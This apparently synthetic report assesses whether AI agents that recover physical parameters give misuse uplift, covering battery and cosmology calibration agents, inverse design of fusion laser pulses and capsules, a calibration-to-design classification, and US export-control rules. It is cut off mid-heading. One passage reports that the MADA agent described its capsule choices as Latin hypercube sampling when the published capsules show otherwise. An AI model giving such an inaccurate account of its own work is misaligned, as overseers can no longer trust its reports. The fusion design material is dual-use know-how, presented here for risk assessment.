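# Judging whether AI tools that recover physical parameters add to the risk of misuse

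## What parameter recovery is, and what "uplift" means

Parameter recovery means estimating a system's physical quantities from data about how the system behaves. Reservoir engineers use the pressures in a well to estimate how easily oil flows through underground rock, and battery engineers use a voltage curve to estimate the porosity of an electrode. This work used to require someone who knew both the physics and the software. Now AI agents do a good part of it. These are language models that plan, run software, read the results and decide what to do next.

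Most of the physical quantities these tools recover are harmless. But some matter to people who want to build or use hazardous technology, and someone then has to judge whether a given tool would help them. That judgement requires a little mathematics and fairly careful definitions.

### The inverse problem

A forward model is a set of equations, or a simulator, that turns physical parameters into predicted observations. With θ for the parameters and y for the observations:

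y = f(θ) + noise

Here f is the forward model, and the noise stands for measurement error and small uncontrolled disturbances. Computing y from θ is usually the easy direction. The inverse problem is to recover θ from y, and it can fail in ways that the forward problem mostly doesn't. *A tutorial on the Bayesian statistical approach to inverse problems* (Waqar, Patel and Simon, 2023) points out that there may be no parameter value that fits the data, many that fit equally well, or one that changes greatly with small errors in the measurements.

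Their example is a lime. They took it cold from a refrigerator, set it on a slab of styrofoam and recorded its temperature as it warmed. Newton's law of cooling makes the flow of heat proportional to the temperature difference between lime and air, which gives the curve

T(t) = T_air + (T_0 − T_air) · e^(−t/λ)

where T_0 is the starting temperature and λ is the time the lime needs to close about 63% of the gap. Physically, λ = C/(hA): C is the heat needed to warm the lime by one degree, A is its surface area, and h is the heat-transfer coefficient, which for a hot object would be its heat-loss coefficient. The forward problem is to pick λ and draw the curve. The inverse problem is to get λ from the thermometer readings.

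Least squares is the classic method. For each candidate λ, subtract the predicted temperature from the measured one at every reading, square the differences and add them up. The λ with the smallest total wins. Bayes' rule keeps more information:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) · p(θ)

The last factor, p(θ), is the prior, the range of values thought plausible before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood, p(y | θ), measures how well each value explains the data. Their product, suitably scaled, is the posterior, the range still plausible afterwards. For the lime, a rough calculation from its size, its weight and textbook constants put λ at 1 hour, give or take 0.3. After the experiment, Waqar and colleagues estimated λ at 0.98 hours, give or take 0.02.

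The two methods are closely related. If the noise follows a bell curve and the prior is flat, the most probable θ is exactly the least-squares answer, as Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2024) show in *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation*. A bell-curve prior adds a penalty for straying from the expected value. The same book notes that a tiny change in the model or the data can make the single best-fitting value jump, whereas the posterior as a whole, under fairly mild conditions, shifts only slightly. A single value reported without its spread is therefore weak evidence that a tool has recovered the parameter.

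Identifiability is whether the data single out one set of parameter values or fit many equally well. The lime's temperature curve determines λ, but not C and h separately. Doubling both leaves the curve unchanged, so no number of thermometer readings can separate them. The usual warning sign is a wide posterior, which may mean, as *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) puts it, that the data contain "insufficient information to recover the input parameter". For the lime, we can still calculate h from λ if we weigh the lime, measure its diameter and look up the specific heat of limes. A handbook can sometimes supply what the data lack, which matters a good deal when the parameter is a sensitive one.

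Many forward models take hours or days to run, so people train a surrogate, a fast learned approximation of the simulator, and search with that instead. This adds some error, but the error is small if the surrogate is good. In the analysis by Bach and colleagues, the error in the posterior is at most proportional to the error in the surrogate.

Calibration means making a model reproduce the measurements of an existing system. It carries different risks from inverse design, which means working back from a desired performance to a design that would achieve it.

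### What agents now automate

Computers have calibrated models for decades. The usual method for slow simulators is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical surrogate to the scores of the runs so far and uses it to choose the next parameter values to try. It works from the scores alone, without using any knowledge of what the parameters mean, such as that porosity relates to how ions move.

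*Battery-Sim-Agent* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for parameter recovery. The simulator is PyBaMM, an openly available program that solves the equations for lithium moving through a battery cell. The unknowns are quantities such as particle radius, electrode thickness and porosity, which are expensive to measure directly and sometimes can't be measured without destroying the cell. The data are voltage, current and capacity.

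The agent starts from published parameter values and a memory stocked with expert rules of thumb. In a warm-up of 20 runs it nudges parameters at random and notes what each nudge did, for instance that a thicker negative electrode raises capacity but crashes the simulation at high currents. Then the main loop begins:

1. The simulator runs, and a program compares its output with the target data. The language model receives the overall errors, specific mismatches (the charging phase is two minutes too short, the voltage plateau sits 0.02 volts too low) and a plot of the two curves.
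2. The model writes down a physical explanation before it changes any number. A premature voltage drop, say, might point to ions moving too slowly through the electrolyte.
3. It proposes changes to the parameters it holds responsible, and the program clips them to physically possible values.
4. The simulator runs again, and the memory keeps the change, the reasoning and the result. This goes on for up to 80 rounds.

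Scoring the agent requires batteries whose true parameters are known, so the test batteries were simulated. Each is based on one of five published parameter sets, with changes hidden from the agent. "Regular" tasks change several parameters together, as a manufacturer might, and "extreme" tasks change one parameter by a lot. The charging rate also varies. Cases that crashed the simulator or barely changed the battery's capacity were thrown out, and 100 tasks of each kind were drawn from the rest. The figures below are average percentage errors between the recovered and the true curves.

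| Published parameter set | Regular: Bayesian optimisation | Regular: agent | Extreme: Bayesian optimisation | Extreme: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen2020 | 212.0 | 12.6 | 159.4 | 23.4 |
| ORegan2022 | 81.7 | 34.2 | 84.6 | 19.4 |
| Ecker2015 | 27.4 | 0.8 | 137.3 | 27.9 |
| Prada2013 | 56.3 | 6.0 | 17.1 | 59.1 |
| Marquis2019 | 13.5 | 1.3 | 8.4 | 48.3 |

On the regular tasks, the agent's error is 58% to 97% lower. On the extreme tasks, Chen and colleagues report that the agent does worse on two of the five batteries. They suggest that the published values were already close to the target there, leaving the agent little to improve.

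The regular-mode advantage is real but probably smaller than it looks. The 212% for Bayesian optimisation has a spread of ±404, so a few very bad runs dominate the average. By root-mean-square error, which is less inflated by small denominators, the same comparison is 2.50 against 1.18, and on the ORegan2022 battery Bayesian optimisation is slightly ahead. In a side test on a single case, differential evolution, a plain evolutionary search, reduced the error to 1.00%. A competent engineer with a better-chosen optimiser might have closed much of the gap.

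Two side results bear more directly on misuse. First, a 20-round run took 322 seconds, against 541 for Bayesian optimisation, so recovering parameters takes only minutes on this kind of problem. Second, the agent doesn't need a frontier model. The main results used OpenAI's o3, which is already old, but the paper also reports tests of the openly downloadable Qwen2.5 models on eight cases. The average error was 30% with the 7-billion-parameter version, 4.0% with 14 billion and 3.3% with 32 billion. Removing the memory of earlier rounds raised the 32-billion version's error from 3.3% to 33%, a far larger increase than switching to the 14-billion version.

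The agent could match the curves without recovering the parameters. For 50 of the invented batteries, the recovered parameters could be checked against the true ones, and the parameter error fell along with the curve error every time. On seven tasks with data from real cells, the curve error was about 3.5%, but nobody knows the true parameters of those cells. The paper doesn't claim that the method can recover parameters that the data cannot identify.

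A cosmology study gives an example of that failure. In *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations*, Tirapongprasert and Ho (2026) had an agent tune twelve parameters of a simulated universe until it reproduced a target measure of how strongly matter clusters at different scales. The agent needed a median of 8.5 simulator runs, against 17.5 for Bayesian optimisation. But it mostly changed only two to five of the parameters, and some values ended further from the truth than they started. The simulation still matched the target to within the noise, because different parameter values can produce the same clustering. A developer who shows that a tool fits data well has therefore not shown that it recovers parameters, and an assessor should ask for evidence that it does.

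Unlike the method it was compared with, the cosmology agent also had the simulator's source code, an approximate simulator that needed little compute, and a written guide with the kind of tuning knowledge that experienced scientists carry in their heads. Some of the saving presumably came from that guidance. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) similarly concludes from agents for fluid dynamics, molecular dynamics, structural mechanics and oil reservoirs that general-purpose language models cannot run high-fidelity simulators well without domain knowledge, structured interfaces and feedback from actual runs. An agent has less to work with in a field whose know-how nobody has written down.

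Agents also build the forward models themselves. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) describes JutulGPT, which takes a request in ordinary language, asks about missing details, writes code for a reservoir simulator, runs it and uses the error messages to repair it. From one paragraph and some follow-up questions, it produced a 300,000-cell model with three rock layers and seven wells, and simulated ten years of water injection. Fresh agents then rebuilt the model from three written descriptions of it, and all three versions ran. The original model had a compressible fluid because of a default setting that no one had consciously chosen. Two of the rebuilt versions treated the fluids as incompressible, and at least one of those two showed visibly different flow as a result. Lie and colleagues name parameter estimation as a natural extension but have not yet demonstrated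 it.

In Earth system models, agents have gone further and rewritten parts of the physics. These models use simplified formulas, called parameterizations, for processes too small for their grid. *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?* (Lamb, 2026) asked ten language models for new formulas for how cloud droplets merge into rain, and let them revise their attempts after feedback from detailed simulations. Of 100 revised candidates, 19 predicted rain mass better than the best published formula. Lamb then retuned the published formula on those simulations, which is ordinary calibration, and only two of the same 100 candidates still beat it, both from Claude Opus 5.5 and by a slight margin.

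### Uplift, and compared with what

That drop from 19 to two illustrates the difficulty with "uplift." Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that is due to the tool, compared with a baseline. The baseline is what the same person could do with the other tools and information available. A claim of uplift means very little unless it states the baseline.

In research on human performance, "uplift" can also mean simply that people work better with AI, with no suggestion of harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it has more than one meaning and because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not show. For misuse, the narrow sense is the right one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets the baseline at the documents, search engines and ordinary software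 that a determined user already has. It expresses uplift as the ratio of the performance of person and AI together to the performance of the person alone. If the person alone could do nothing, the ratio is infinite, and the paper treats that as a warning flag in its own right.

For physics tools, "ordinary software" covers a lot, including PyBaMM and good optimisers, which are open to anyone. An example from medicine shows how much the size of the uplift then depends on which software the AI is compared with and how long each simulation run takes. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) describes fitting a ten-parameter model of anal cancer. An agent used 16 runs, a modern form of Bayesian optimisation used 110, and Nelder–Mead, a much older search method, used several hundred to several thousand. The agent therefore needed 94 fewer runs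 than Bayesian optimisation. If a run takes a minute, this shortens the work by about an hour and a half, which it would be odd to call uplift in any worrying sense, but if a run takes a day and runs must go one after another, the difference is about three months.

Dual use is a broader idea than uplift. Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Much of physics fits that definition, so the label alone tells us very little. We learn that harm is possible, but not who could now cause it or how bad it could be.

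*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) was an early paper to separate two ways AI could add to the risk of misuse. Sandbrink argued that chatbots mainly make existing capabilities available to more people, while specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological agents mainly extend what the most sophisticated groups can do. In this report's terms, chatbots lower the skill floor, the least skill needed to do something harmful, and design tools raise the harm ceiling, the worst harm the most skilled could do. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at the time, but also recognised that a language model operating a specialised tool could both lower the floor and raise the ceiling.

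An agent that runs a simulator is that combination. It is most likely to raise the floor, because a user can now ask in plain words for something that used to take years of training. Its effect on the ceiling is harder to judge. An expert mostly gains speed, which raises the ceiling only if time was the constraint. The two winning rain formulas suggest that agents also occasionally do slightly better than good existing work in a field with excellent reference data.

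The question is when a recovered number, or a tool that recovers such numbers on demand, changes what a misuser can do. The answer can differ for the number and the tool. Chen and colleagues argue that their agent offers no meaningful help to malicious users because electrode thicknesses and porosities are already in the public literature. That seems right for the numbers. But the researchers also describe the framework as simulator-agnostic in principle, and the public availability of battery data doesn't show what would happen if someone connected the same loop to a different simulator.

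There seems to be no official procedure for judging whether a physics tool adds to the risk of misuse, so an assessor has to borrow steps from fusion research, nuclear classification, export control, warhead verification and biosecurity. The assessor should first establish whether the tool calibrates something that exists or designs something new, then check whether export-control or classification law already sets a limit. The next step is to find out what is already public and how far the recovery narrows what remained unknown. Because a misuser seldom lacks only a number, the assessor should then trace the rest of the path from the parameter to actual harm and, where possible, test what people achieve with and without the tool. The assessor should score the tool and decide how to release it only after these steps. How far to trust the people making these judgements is a separate problem,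 best addressed before working through complete cases.

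## Telling calibration from design

The source code of a parameter-recovery tool usually doesn't show whether the tool is used for calibration or design. In both cases, the program reduces the mismatch between a simulator's output and a target curve, and the calculation is the same whether someone measured that curve or made it up.

### One algorithm, two jobs

The lime from the previous section shows how little has to change. Its temperature readings gave λ = 0.98 hours. Suppose a grocer now wants fruit that warms half as fast. Someone draws the slower curve, feeds it to the same least-squares code and gets λ = 1.96 hours. For a sphere, the formula λ = C/(hA) becomes

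λ = ρcr / (3h)

where ρ is the density of the fruit, c its specific heat and r its radius, so the grocer should look for limes of twice the radius. Nobody measured the second curve, and no such lime may exist. The answer also assumes that h is the same for a larger fruit, which is only roughly true, and readings from the small lime can't show how far off it is.

Statisticians have turned this swap into a formal method. Ehrett, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Coupling material and mechanical design processes via computer model calibration*, start from the standard equation for calibrating a computer model:

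y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

This is the forward-model equation from the previous section, with η for the simulator and ε for the noise. It also includes x, the known conditions, and δ, the simulator's systematic error (the "model discrepancy"). In ordinary calibration, y is data. Ehrett and colleagues replace the data with performance targets and apply Bayes' rule as before, so the posterior covers the settings that would bring the system closest to the target.

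They used this data-fitting method to design a composite material for a wind turbine blade. They could vary the share of filler in the composite and a thickness, and they wanted a blade that bent little, twisted little and cost little. They trained a surrogate on 500 runs of a structural simulator. Their first target combined the best value of each outcome from those runs, which no single blade had achieved. They then roughly mapped the trade-off between cost and performance and moved the target to the point of diminishing returns. The average predicted cost fell from $207 to $141 per square metre, with bending and twisting almost unchanged. The $207 is an average over the whole permitted range of settings, so a competent engineer might have found much of the saving without the method.

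In machine learning the two jobs often share a name. Ren, Padilla and Malof (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Inverse Models over time, and the Neural-Adjoint method*, define their task as finding "the hidden parameters of a natural system", but one of their four test problems is the design of a metamaterial, an artificial material with engineered electromagnetic properties. Their method trains a neural network as a surrogate, freezes it, and then adjusts the inputs in small steps:

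x_new = x_old − α · ∂L/∂x

L is the mismatch between the network's output and the target, and α sets the step size. The formula is the same for a natural system and for a metamaterial.

The terms used in a tool's documentation don't help much either. Wilkinson (2023), in *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models*, lists model fitting, parameter estimation, inverse problem and model tuning as other names for calibration. In *Bayesian Adaptive Calibration and Optimal Design* (2024), "optimal design" means choosing the simulation settings that reveal most about the unknown parameters, which is part of calibration. "Target" is even less helpful, because it can mean a figure the model has to reproduce, as in the disease model that Gómez-Guillén and colleagues fitted, while in laser fusion it often means the fuel pellet. An assessor who searches the documentation for "design" or "target"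 will therefore flag harmless tools and miss risky ones.

### Five questions that separate them

What does separate the two jobs is how people use the tool and what they get from it.

1. *Is the target measured or desired?* A voltage curve recorded from a battery on a bench is measured. The same curve stretched to show 10% more capacity is desired.
2. *Does the object exist?* Calibration needs something to take data from. A designer may be describing something that nobody has built.
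3. *Are the outputs properties of nature or choices an engineer makes?* Ehrett and colleagues put this precisely: a calibration parameter is an input to the simulator only, while a design setting is also an input to the real system.
4. *Does the search maximise performance?* Calibration is finished when the model matches the system, including a system that works badly.
5. *Does the search go beyond known designs?* A search may return a slight variation on something published, or it may return something no one has tried.

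A vibration damper in *Advances in Bayesian Probabilistic Modeling for Industrial Applications* (2020) illustrates the third question. The model has two calibration parameters (a friction coefficient and the background damping of the structure) and two design variables (the force that presses the damper into place and the strength of the shaking). A technician can increase the pressing force by tightening the damper, but cannot directly adjust the friction coefficient.

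Tirapongprasert and Ho's cosmology agent counts as calibration on every question, since nobody can choose how much matter the universe contains. The battery agent from the previous section is harder to place. It fits measured curves from existing cells and doesn't try to improve the cells, so it counts as calibration on most of the questions. But the manufacturer chooses the electrode thickness, so a buyer who recovers it from a cell has recovered part of someone else's design.

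We can call that kind of recovery "reconstruction." It is harmless for a battery, but a parameter reconstructed from a hazardous device could be more useful to a misuser than a newly designed one, because the device is known to work. Anyone assessing a tool that its developer says "only calibrates" should therefore also ask what it calibrates.

Finding several answers is a problem in calibration, because it means the true parameters can't be identified, but in design it gives the designer a choice. Evidence that a tool can't identify parameters is therefore a good argument that it won't reveal a hidden quantity, but it doesn't show that the tool can't be used for design.

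### The laser pulse system

In inertial confinement fusion, powerful lasers compress a small pellet of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fuse. The result depends heavily on the pulse shape, which is how the laser's power rises and falls over a few billionths of a second. Designers normally try a pulse in a simulator, adjust it and try again. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to work in the opposite direction. A user specifies the pellet and the desired outcomes, and the system returns a pulse.

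They built it in four steps:

1. They produced a million examples with LILAC, a one-dimensional simulator of the implosion. Each example links a pulse, stored as 256 numbers, and five properties of the pellet to twelve outcomes, such as energy yield. Some inputs were random, and others were variations on implosions already known to perform well.
2. They trained a surrogate to predict the outcomes. Its average error was 1.4%. They then froze it, so that later training could not change it.
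3. They trained the inverse model with three penalties: for departing from the known pulse, for missing the wanted outcomes according to the surrogate, and for using more energy than the known pulse. Early in training only the first penalty applied, because the model's first attempts were too incoherent for the surrogate to judge.
4. They ran pulses from the two best versions through LILAC itself. The outcomes missed the request by 2.07% with a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a pulse and so gives a different one each time, and by 2.01% with an LSTM, an older kind of network that here gives one fixed answer per request.

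In these tests, every request described outcomes that a known pulse had already produced, so the system was copying that pulse or, at most, finding another way to produce the same outcomes. Judged by the third question, it was a design tool from the start because a laser operator chooses the pulse, but its makers had so far checked it only against known answers.

Then they changed one number. They took a pulse that already performed well, raised its yield by 10% in the request, and left the other outcomes alone:

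wanted yield = 1.10 × known yield

This multiplication turns reconstruction into design, because the request no longer describes the result of the known pulse. The researchers used the same inverse model without retraining it. For each starting pulse, they generated 20 candidates and rejected any that used more energy than the original, had a frequency content too unlike the original's, or fell short of the wanted yield according to the surrogate. From the rest, they kept the one with the highest predicted yield, so the search also maximised performance.

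They did this for 60 starting pulses and ran the winning pulses through LILAC. The mean gain in yield was 17.74% with the diffusion model and 2.79% with the LSTM. With the diffusion model, 86% of the new pulses exceeded the 10% target.

The LSTM reproduced the original pulses far more closely than the diffusion model, with about one-fiftieth of the reconstruction error, and it did slightly better on the simulated outcomes. Yet it achieved less than a sixth of the diffusion model's gain, probably because it gives one fixed answer, while the diffusion model offered 20 different candidates to select from. A low error on known cases is a poor guide to what a tool can design, so an assessor who wants to know about design has to test it directly.

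Luna Gutierrez and colleagues call the generated pulses novel, and they measured how far each one lies from the nearest pulse in the training data. The average distance was 0.7048, against 0.7125 for simulated pulses that the model had never seen, so the generated pulses were about as close to the training data as ordinary ones. But they measured this on ordinary requests for a group of pellets held out of training. The pulses optimised for yield had only the frequency limit to keep them close to known designs. This suggests that the system finds new pulses close to known designs, but nobody has shown how it behaves far from them.

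Most of the computation goes into the million simulations. Once the inverse model is trained, a user can generate pulses without the simulator or the surrogate, and the diffusion model produces almost 2,000 a second on a single high-end graphics chip. Access to the trained model therefore partly replaces access to the simulator, although a careful user would still want the simulator to check the result.

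### Livermore's design assistant

The pulse system takes a fixed kind of request, whereas users of the Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, state the objective in plain English while the system is running. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) applies MADA to the fuel capsule, with the thicknesses of five layers as the free inputs.

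Several language-model agents share the work. A planning agent breaks up the user's request. A simulation agent edits the input files of MARBL, the laboratory's physics code, and a job-management agent runs the simulations on a supercomputer and restarts any that fail. An inverse-design agent analyzes the results and picks the next capsules to try. About 3,000 simulations are enough to train a surrogate (Shachar and colleagues call it an emulator), and training takes roughly an hour on four accelerator chips. A surrogate prediction takes microseconds, compared with about five minutes for a MARBL run.

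In the worked example, the user asks for 20 varied capsules and wants to know which ones cross the Meldner curve. This curve marks the combinations of temperature and areal density (the density of the compressed fuel times its thickness) above which fusion burn should run away. The surrogate plots each capsule's path, and the language model uses the image to choose what to change. One of the first 20 capsules crossed the curve, then 15 of the next 20, and all 20 in the final round. This is design from the first prompt, because the target is a result the user wants, the capsules don't exist, and their thicknesses are an engineer's choices.

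The count overstates the agent's performance. Much of the second batch consists of small changes to the one capsule that had worked, and the final 20 are near-copies of each other, so a high success rate is unsurprising. The best areal density among the capsules that crossed is more informative, and it roughly tripled. The first batch was also a weak start, and eight of its 20 capsules returned no result. The agent described its choices as Latin hypercube sampling, a method that spreads points evenly by shuffling each variable separately, but the first ten capsules in the published list get thicker in all five layers at once, which separate shuffling would almost never produce.

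Shachar and colleagues acknowledge that a more traditional optimiser would also have succeeded. *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (2026), which tried language models on a particle calorimeter and a magnetic spectrometer, similarly recommends using them to propose and organise designs while established optimisers extract the best performance. In *NeutronGym* (2026), a set of neutron-instrument design tasks for agents, every family of tasks must first withstand attempts that use no language model. Four of its makers' own task designs failed that check. MADA's demonstration would be stronger with a similar check. Without one, it is good evidence that a person can run the whole design loop by conversation, which lowers the skill required, but weak evidence that the agent designs better than existing software.

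The general framework is easy to get. Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026) present MADA as a way to speed up scientific discovery by replacing hand-written scripts, and LLNL's *MADA Setup Reference Card* (2026) points users to public code repositories for building their own agents. The fusion paper, however, states that no public data or software supports it. A reviewer should therefore ask separately whether the agent loop and the physics it runs on are available.

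### Simulated and real performance

A design can look good only because the surrogate is wrong. Ren and colleagues found that an unrestricted search often ends outside the range of the surrogate's training data, where the surrogate is badly wrong but still predicts success. Adding a "boundary loss", a penalty for leaving that range, greatly improved the results. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues had the same problem when they optimised twelve pulse parameters directly against a surrogate. The outcome error was 10%, compared with 1.93% for their diffusion model.

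Running the winning designs through the full simulator catches this kind of error. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues did so for the yield gains. The threshold crossings in the MADA paper are surrogate predictions, and the paper does not report rerunning the best capsule in MARBL. The 17.74% yield gain therefore rests on stronger evidence than the result that "all 20 crossed".

Even a surrogate that matched its simulator perfectly would share the simulator's faults. LILAC models the implosion in one dimension, so it can't represent a lopsided one. To get closer to reality, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues retrained their system on 300 real laser shots, holding back 30% for testing. The surrogate's error rose to 8%, and the outcome error of the generated pulses rose to 8.8%. But nobody fired those pulses. The paper defines outcome error by comparing the requested outcome with the surrogate's prediction,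 so the 8.8% is an estimate from a model that is off by 8%. The retraining therefore doesn't show whether the 17.74% gain, which is a result about LILAC, would hold in real shots.

Shachar and colleagues acknowledge that before anyone could use their workflow for experiments, it would need calibration to experimental data, an account of the uncertainties, a treatment of model discrepancy, and validation against what instruments measure.

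Past experiments can close much of this gap, but only for people who have the records, so the gap is not permanent protection. LLNL reports on its *Computational Science* news page that an AI-driven model predicted fusion ignition days before the laboratory achieved it in 2022. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues also cite earlier work at the University of Rochester's OMEGA laser facility, where statistical models calibrated on experimental data helped to triple the fusion yield. The reviewer should find out who holds measurements of the real system and whether the tool comes with them.

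### Is it only one prompt away?

The OMEGA result also supports the best argument against drawing this distinction, which is that a designer needs a calibrated model. Jones, Oakley and Purshouse (2019), in *Toward a unified framework for model calibration and optimisation*, describe virtual engineering as two stages, first developing a simulation model and then using it to optimise a design. *Simultaneous Bayesian Calibration and Engineering Design* merges the two in a single calculation and applies it to a vibration isolator. An agent can also go from one stage to the next by itself. *GRACE* (2026), an agent for particle and nuclear physics, reads a published paper, builds a runnable toy version of the experiment and then looks for changes to the detector that would improve it. If calibration and design are separated only by an instruction to improve the result, a reviewer achieves very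 little by classifying a tool as calibration.

This is right about the software but only partly right about what a user can achieve, because a calibrated model still lacks three things that design requires.

One is validity outside the calibrated range. Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, give a problem that shows how badly a good fit can mislead. A light fluid holds up a heavier one, and a small ripple on the boundary between them grows. While the ripple is small, its height follows

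η(t) = η₀ · cosh(γt)

where η₀ is the starting height and γ the growth rate. With their numbers, η₀ is 1 micrometre, the wavelength is 100 micrometres and γ comes to about 1.6 per nanosecond. After 1 nanosecond the ripple is 2.6 micrometres high. After 3.3 nanoseconds the formula gives 100. But once the ripple reaches about a tenth of its wavelength, just before 1.9 nanoseconds, the growth settles to a steady speed. The height at 3.3 nanoseconds is then only about 33 micrometres. Someone who calibrated γ on the first nanosecond would have an excellent fit and a prediction three times too high.

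Language models have trouble with this too. Of the four best models that Radha and colleagues tested, two noted that the simple formula no longer held at the later time, and none calculated the later height correctly. In the wider benchmark of 250 fusion questions, 58% to 71% of each model's numerical answers contained critical errors. Those models had no internet access or retrieved literature, and they are no longer the strongest. A newer one, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked out a suitable model for the ripple when it had tools and follow-up questions. A reviewer can therefore count on this obstacle in some fields today, but should expect it to shrink.

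Calibrated values can also change with the design. The abstract of *Simultaneous Bayesian Calibration and Engineering Design* discusses calibration parameters that depend on the inputs the designer wants to change. In the damper example, the friction coefficient estimated at one clamping force might not hold at another. The abstract proposes choosing new measurements as the work proceeds, which requires a real system to measure.

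Design also needs a performance objective, which can be hard to specify well. Shachar and colleagues point out that a capsule chosen to maximize energy may fail if anything deviates slightly from plan, so human designers weigh several objectives, which used to take expertise. MADA lets a user state a rough goal in English and has the agent try different objectives, so the objective is now the easiest of the three to supply.

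Finally, someone must be able to vary the inputs that a builder controls. Many calibration tools expose only quantities like friction coefficients or cosmological constants, and rewording the prompt does not turn these into something a person could build. But an agent with permission to edit a simulator's input files can also change geometry and materials.

An agent supplies all three when it can run new simulations in the region of the new design and check the results there against data or well-tested physics, when it accepts a goal from the user, and when it can edit the builder's inputs. MADA accepts a goal and can edit the inputs. It can also run new simulations in any region, which makes its results valid relative to MARBL, though not yet relative to a real capsule. The battery agent is close to supplying all three. Its simulator solves physical equations and its inputs include electrode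 thickness, so replacing the measured curve with a desired one would turn it into a design tool, though its results would still need to be checked on a real cell. The cosmology agent can't be turned into a design tool by any prompt.

### A classification for reviewers

These considerations give five classes. They describe what the tool does, and are separate from the legal terms for developing or using a technology.

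| Class | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration of nature | Measured target; nobody can set the outputs | Cosmology agent |
| Reconstruction | Measured target; the outputs are choices that the maker of an existing object made | Battery agent |
| Reproduction | The target is the result of a known design; the outputs are an engineer's choices | Laser pulse system on known pulses |
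| Design in a known region | Desired target; the search stays near known designs or within the range its simulations cover | Turbine blade; laser pulse system with 10% more yield; MADA |
| Design beyond it | Desired target; the search leaves that range, and someone has checked the results there | None of the systems above |

A tool belongs in the highest class that its users can reach without retraining it or obtaining something they don't have. The laser pulse system therefore counts as a design tool even if a user only copies known pulses. The battery agent counts as a reconstruction tool if its operator accepts only files of measured data, and as a design tool if users can upload any curve. *GRACE* is a design tool because its second stage comes with the first.

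Along with the class, the reviewer should record whether the results have been checked against a surrogate, the full simulator, or an experiment. The reviewer should also reassess the class whenever someone connects the tool to a different simulator or gives it wider permissions, because either change can move the tool from calibration to design even if the fitting code stays the same.

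## Checking the legal lines: export control and nuclear classification

A reviewer should check the law before weighing any risk. Exporting some numbers requires a licence, however harmless they look, and a few numbers are classified under nuclear law even if the person who worked them out never saw a classified document. In either case, the reviewer may not be allowed to email the result to a colleague for a second opinion.

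In the United States, the two bodies of rules that matter most are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial and dual-use items, and the Atomic Energy Act, which covers nuclear secrets. Neither is written in terms of uplift, though the criteria for nuclear secrets use a similar idea.

### What counts as controlled technology

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the EAR and sorts items into commodities, software and technology. Software means programs. Technology is the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, or to install, maintain or repair it. It can take any form, including a conversation, and the regulations give models, formulae and tables among the examples. Three of these words have definitions of their own:

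- *Development* is everything before serial production, such as design research, design analysis, layouts, and building and testing prototypes.
- *Production* is every stage of making the item, including assembly, inspection and quality assurance.
- *Use* means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

These terms don't correspond to the five classes in the previous section. For example, recovering an electrode thickness from a purchased battery is reconstruction, but a rival manufacturer might need the same number for production. Other recovered numbers, such as the average density of matter in the universe, aren't technology because nobody needs them to build or run anything. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, information that isn't technology isn't subject to the EAR.

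With some exclusions, every item in the United States and every item of American origin anywhere is subject to the EAR, but an exporter needs a licence only where another part of the regulations requires one. Whether a licence is required often depends on the Commerce Control List. An item that is subject to the EAR but isn't on the list is labelled EAR99.

For technology connected with a listed item, the important word is "required", which covers only the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the performance, characteristics or functions that the list controls. The Bureau's example is a product that the list controls only if it operates at 400 MHz or more. With technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can make a version that runs at up to 399 MHz. Adding D and E lets it reach 400 MHz, so only D and E are "required".

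The same test applies to a hypothetical control on batteries that store more than 400 watt-hours per kilogram. Suppose an agent recovers five parameters from a battery that stores 420. Four match those of ordinary batteries, and the fifth, an unusual porosity, explains the extra capacity. Only the porosity is required technology, and it remains so even if an ordinary product shares it. If the agent can't determine the porosity from the data, it has recovered nothing that this control covers.

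The definitions don't state how accurate an estimate has to be. A posterior that puts the porosity anywhere between 20% and 60% would hardly help anyone make the battery, so it seems unlikely to be "peculiarly responsible" for anything. But this argument rests on the wording of the definitions, and a reviewer should ask a lawyer before relying on it.

The current regulations don't define "peculiarly responsible", though the Bureau proposed a definition in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. The best guide is a note under a related term, "specially designed", which compares a garage door opener with controlled equipment that sets off explosive charges electrically. The opener also sends a coded signal, but its range is short and its coding is simple, so it doesn't have the properties that matter. Equipment meets the standard when it has a "direct and proximate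 causal relationship" to the controlled function, one that is "central or special". By analogy, a recovered number doesn't meet the standard just because it could be of some help with a listed item.

Some entries have no numerical threshold. For one class of military aircraft, the controlled characteristic is that the aircraft is for military use. Any technology peculiar to giving the aircraft that characteristic counts as "required", "regardless of significance".

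### What publication takes out

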